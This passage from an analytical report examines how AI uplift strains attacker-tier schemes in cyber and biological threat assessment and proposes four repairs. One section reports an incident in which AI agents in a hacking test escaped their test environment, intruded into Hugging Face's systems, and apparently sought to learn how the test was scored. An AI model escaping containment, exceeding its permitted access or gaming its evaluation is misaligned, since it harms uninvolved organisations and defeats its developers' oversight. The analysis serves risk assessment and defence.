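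Weak attackers have therefore probably gained more in proportion, while strong ones still carry out the most damaging individual operations. But headlines overstate the evidence that weak attackers have gained more. Few published cases involve a demonstrable beginner, and none includes a measure of what the attacker could do before using AI. In a 2026 hacking contest, experienced teams gained more from AI agents than inexperienced teams did, which is another reason to doubt the claim.

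### What AI does not supply

AI leaves several of an attacker's needs unmet, and some matter much more in one field than in the other.

In most cases, the intent to cause harm still comes from people. Cybercrime is profitable, so many people are willing to attempt it. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and learning biology from an AI model doesn't give others a reason to start one.

A biological attack depends heavily on materials and physical skill, which matter little in a cyberattack. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices rarely turned AI's advice into finished work.

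AI may even make secrecy harder. Google found that the AI attack frameworks it saw in 2026 gained speed but lost stealth, and left recognisable traces. The operators of two of the systems it studied had left their own servers exposed. People who use a commercial model also leave a record with the company, and Anthropic was able to study 832 accounts only because it had such records. Attackers can avoid leaving this record by running an open-weight model, but noisy behaviour inside the victim's network can still expose them. This helps preserve the top cyber tiers, where attackers need to stay hidden for years.

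Money is a partial exception. Google named the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some have responded by stealing both. Mandiant handled cases in which criminals broke into a company's cloud account and ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day at the company's expense. In the worst cases the total reached $1 million, which is the whole budget of an OC3 operation in RAND's scheme.

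These differences make biological tiers more stable than cyber tiers. Cyber tiers mostly measure the ability to find flaws, write tools and coordinate a team, all of which an AI agent can partly do. Biological tiers also measure laboratory experience and facilities, which an agent can't provide through text. AI could still make biological tiers less informative. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory without AI help, but only 3.6 times as likely in his AI scenario. The PhDs still rank higher, but the distinction is much less useful to an analyst. His scenario is hypothetical, whereas in cybersecurity the gap between tiers has begun to narrow in real cases.

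### An intrusion that no person directed

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 poses a different problem because nobody had told the AI agents to attack the company. In every case so far, a person chose to attack and used AI to do it. Here, OpenAI's staff had set up a hacking test, but the agents left their test environment and, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, got into parts of Hugging Face's systems through exposed credentials and software flaws.

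A tier can describe the methods Hugging Face had to withstand, since its defenders could rate them as they would any other attacker's. The attributes behind the tier fit less well. METR reported in August 2026, after an independent investigation, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Counted as staff, those 700 would fall between RAND's OC4, with 100 people, and OC5, with 1,000. OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July, which matches the working time of an OC1 amateur. The agents had no budget of their own and used OpenAI's computers. Even the staff count is misleading, because 700 copies of similar models lack the range of experience that RAND assumes in a large team.

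Intent is harder still. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face and no demands, so an analyst studying the company's likely enemies would have had no reason to list them. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* separates adversarial threats from accidents, structural failures such as faulty software, and natural events. The intrusion looked adversarial from Hugging Face's side but was closer to a structural failure from OpenAI's, though the system that failed could look for a way around its barriers.

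The classification affects which safeguards developers need. Identity checks, account closures and the threat of prosecution are safeguards against human attackers, but none would have stopped an agent already running inside OpenAI. The relevant safeguards there are better isolation and monitoring. Responsibility also shifts from an outside attacker to the developer. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

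A tier can record how strong an attack by an AI system was, but it can't help predict who would launch one or why, so a developer needs a separate threat model for its own systems.

### Four ways to repair the tiers

The simplest fix is to rate the person and the AI together, so that a novice with a particular model gets whatever tier the pair can reach. This measures what defenders care about, and Goemans and colleagues already define uplift as a move to a higher tier. But the rating goes out of date with each new model, and it hides the baseline unless evaluators also record what the person could do alone.

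Combined ratings such as Anthropic's score can also hide whether the risk comes mainly from the actor or from the model. Suppose one account scores 30 for the actor, 10 for the model's contribution and 10 for harm, while another scores 5, 35 and 10. Both total 50, but the first belongs to a dangerous person whom the model hardly helps, and the second to an unremarkable person whom it helps a great deal. Banning the account makes sense in the first case, but the second suggests a problem with the model, because anyone else could get the same help. A developer needs the separate scores to tell these cases apart.

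Rating attackers by cost and computing budget suits cyberattacks, where AISI found that models succeed more often with more computing. Money is easier to measure than skill, and evaluators can recalculate how much computing it buys whenever prices change, but it is hard to decide which price to use. IT-Administrator reports that resellers of stolen AI access on Russian- and Chinese-language markets charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed in its larger tests would cost between $5 and $1,250. An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could afford 200 such runs at the lowest price and none at the highest. A sensible rating would therefore count the computing an attacker can obtain, including by theft, rather than the attacker's money. This change would help little in biology, where more computing doesn't give an attacker hands-on laboratory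 practice.

A third proposal is to rank attackers by how far their attacks get. Someone who only drafts phishing emails ranks below someone who moves through a network and removes data. Investigators can observe this without knowing who the attacker is, so it works for the Hugging Face intrusion too. But reaching a late stage against a badly defended company may take less ability than reaching an early one against a bank. Anthropic also expects the late stages to become common as more attackers use AI for them. Guru and colleagues would instead consider how much of the attack the AI coordinates by itself. ATT&CK has no category for this coordination, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

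The remaining repair, suggested by Musheno's ladder in the CSIS primer, is to list what each actor still lacks. The table applies all four repairs to three cases.

| Repair | Six-hour theft of credentials | Novice using a chatbot for biology | Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and AI together | A small group working at a large group's scale | Strong on paper, weak in the laboratory | The AI alone, with no person to rate |
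| Cost and computing | Misleading if the victim's systems did the work | Says little about laboratory success | Large, but paid for by OpenAI |
| Stage reached | Theft completed | Planning | Inside the victim's systems |
| What was still missing | Possibly stealth | Practice, materials and a laboratory | Access, until the agents found exposed credentials |

The list of missing needs works best for the novice, because it shows which obstacles remain and therefore where a safeguard could help. If a group lacks only materials, screening by suppliers matters more than another filter on a chatbot. The method also handles uneven attackers, who fit badly into any single tier. But it gives no ranking, so a company can't easily turn it into a threshold. Analysts may also leave out a need or wrongly assume that an actor can't meet one. For example, OpenAI's test environment was supposed to deny the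 agents any route to another company, so anyone listing what they lacked in early July would have put such a route first.
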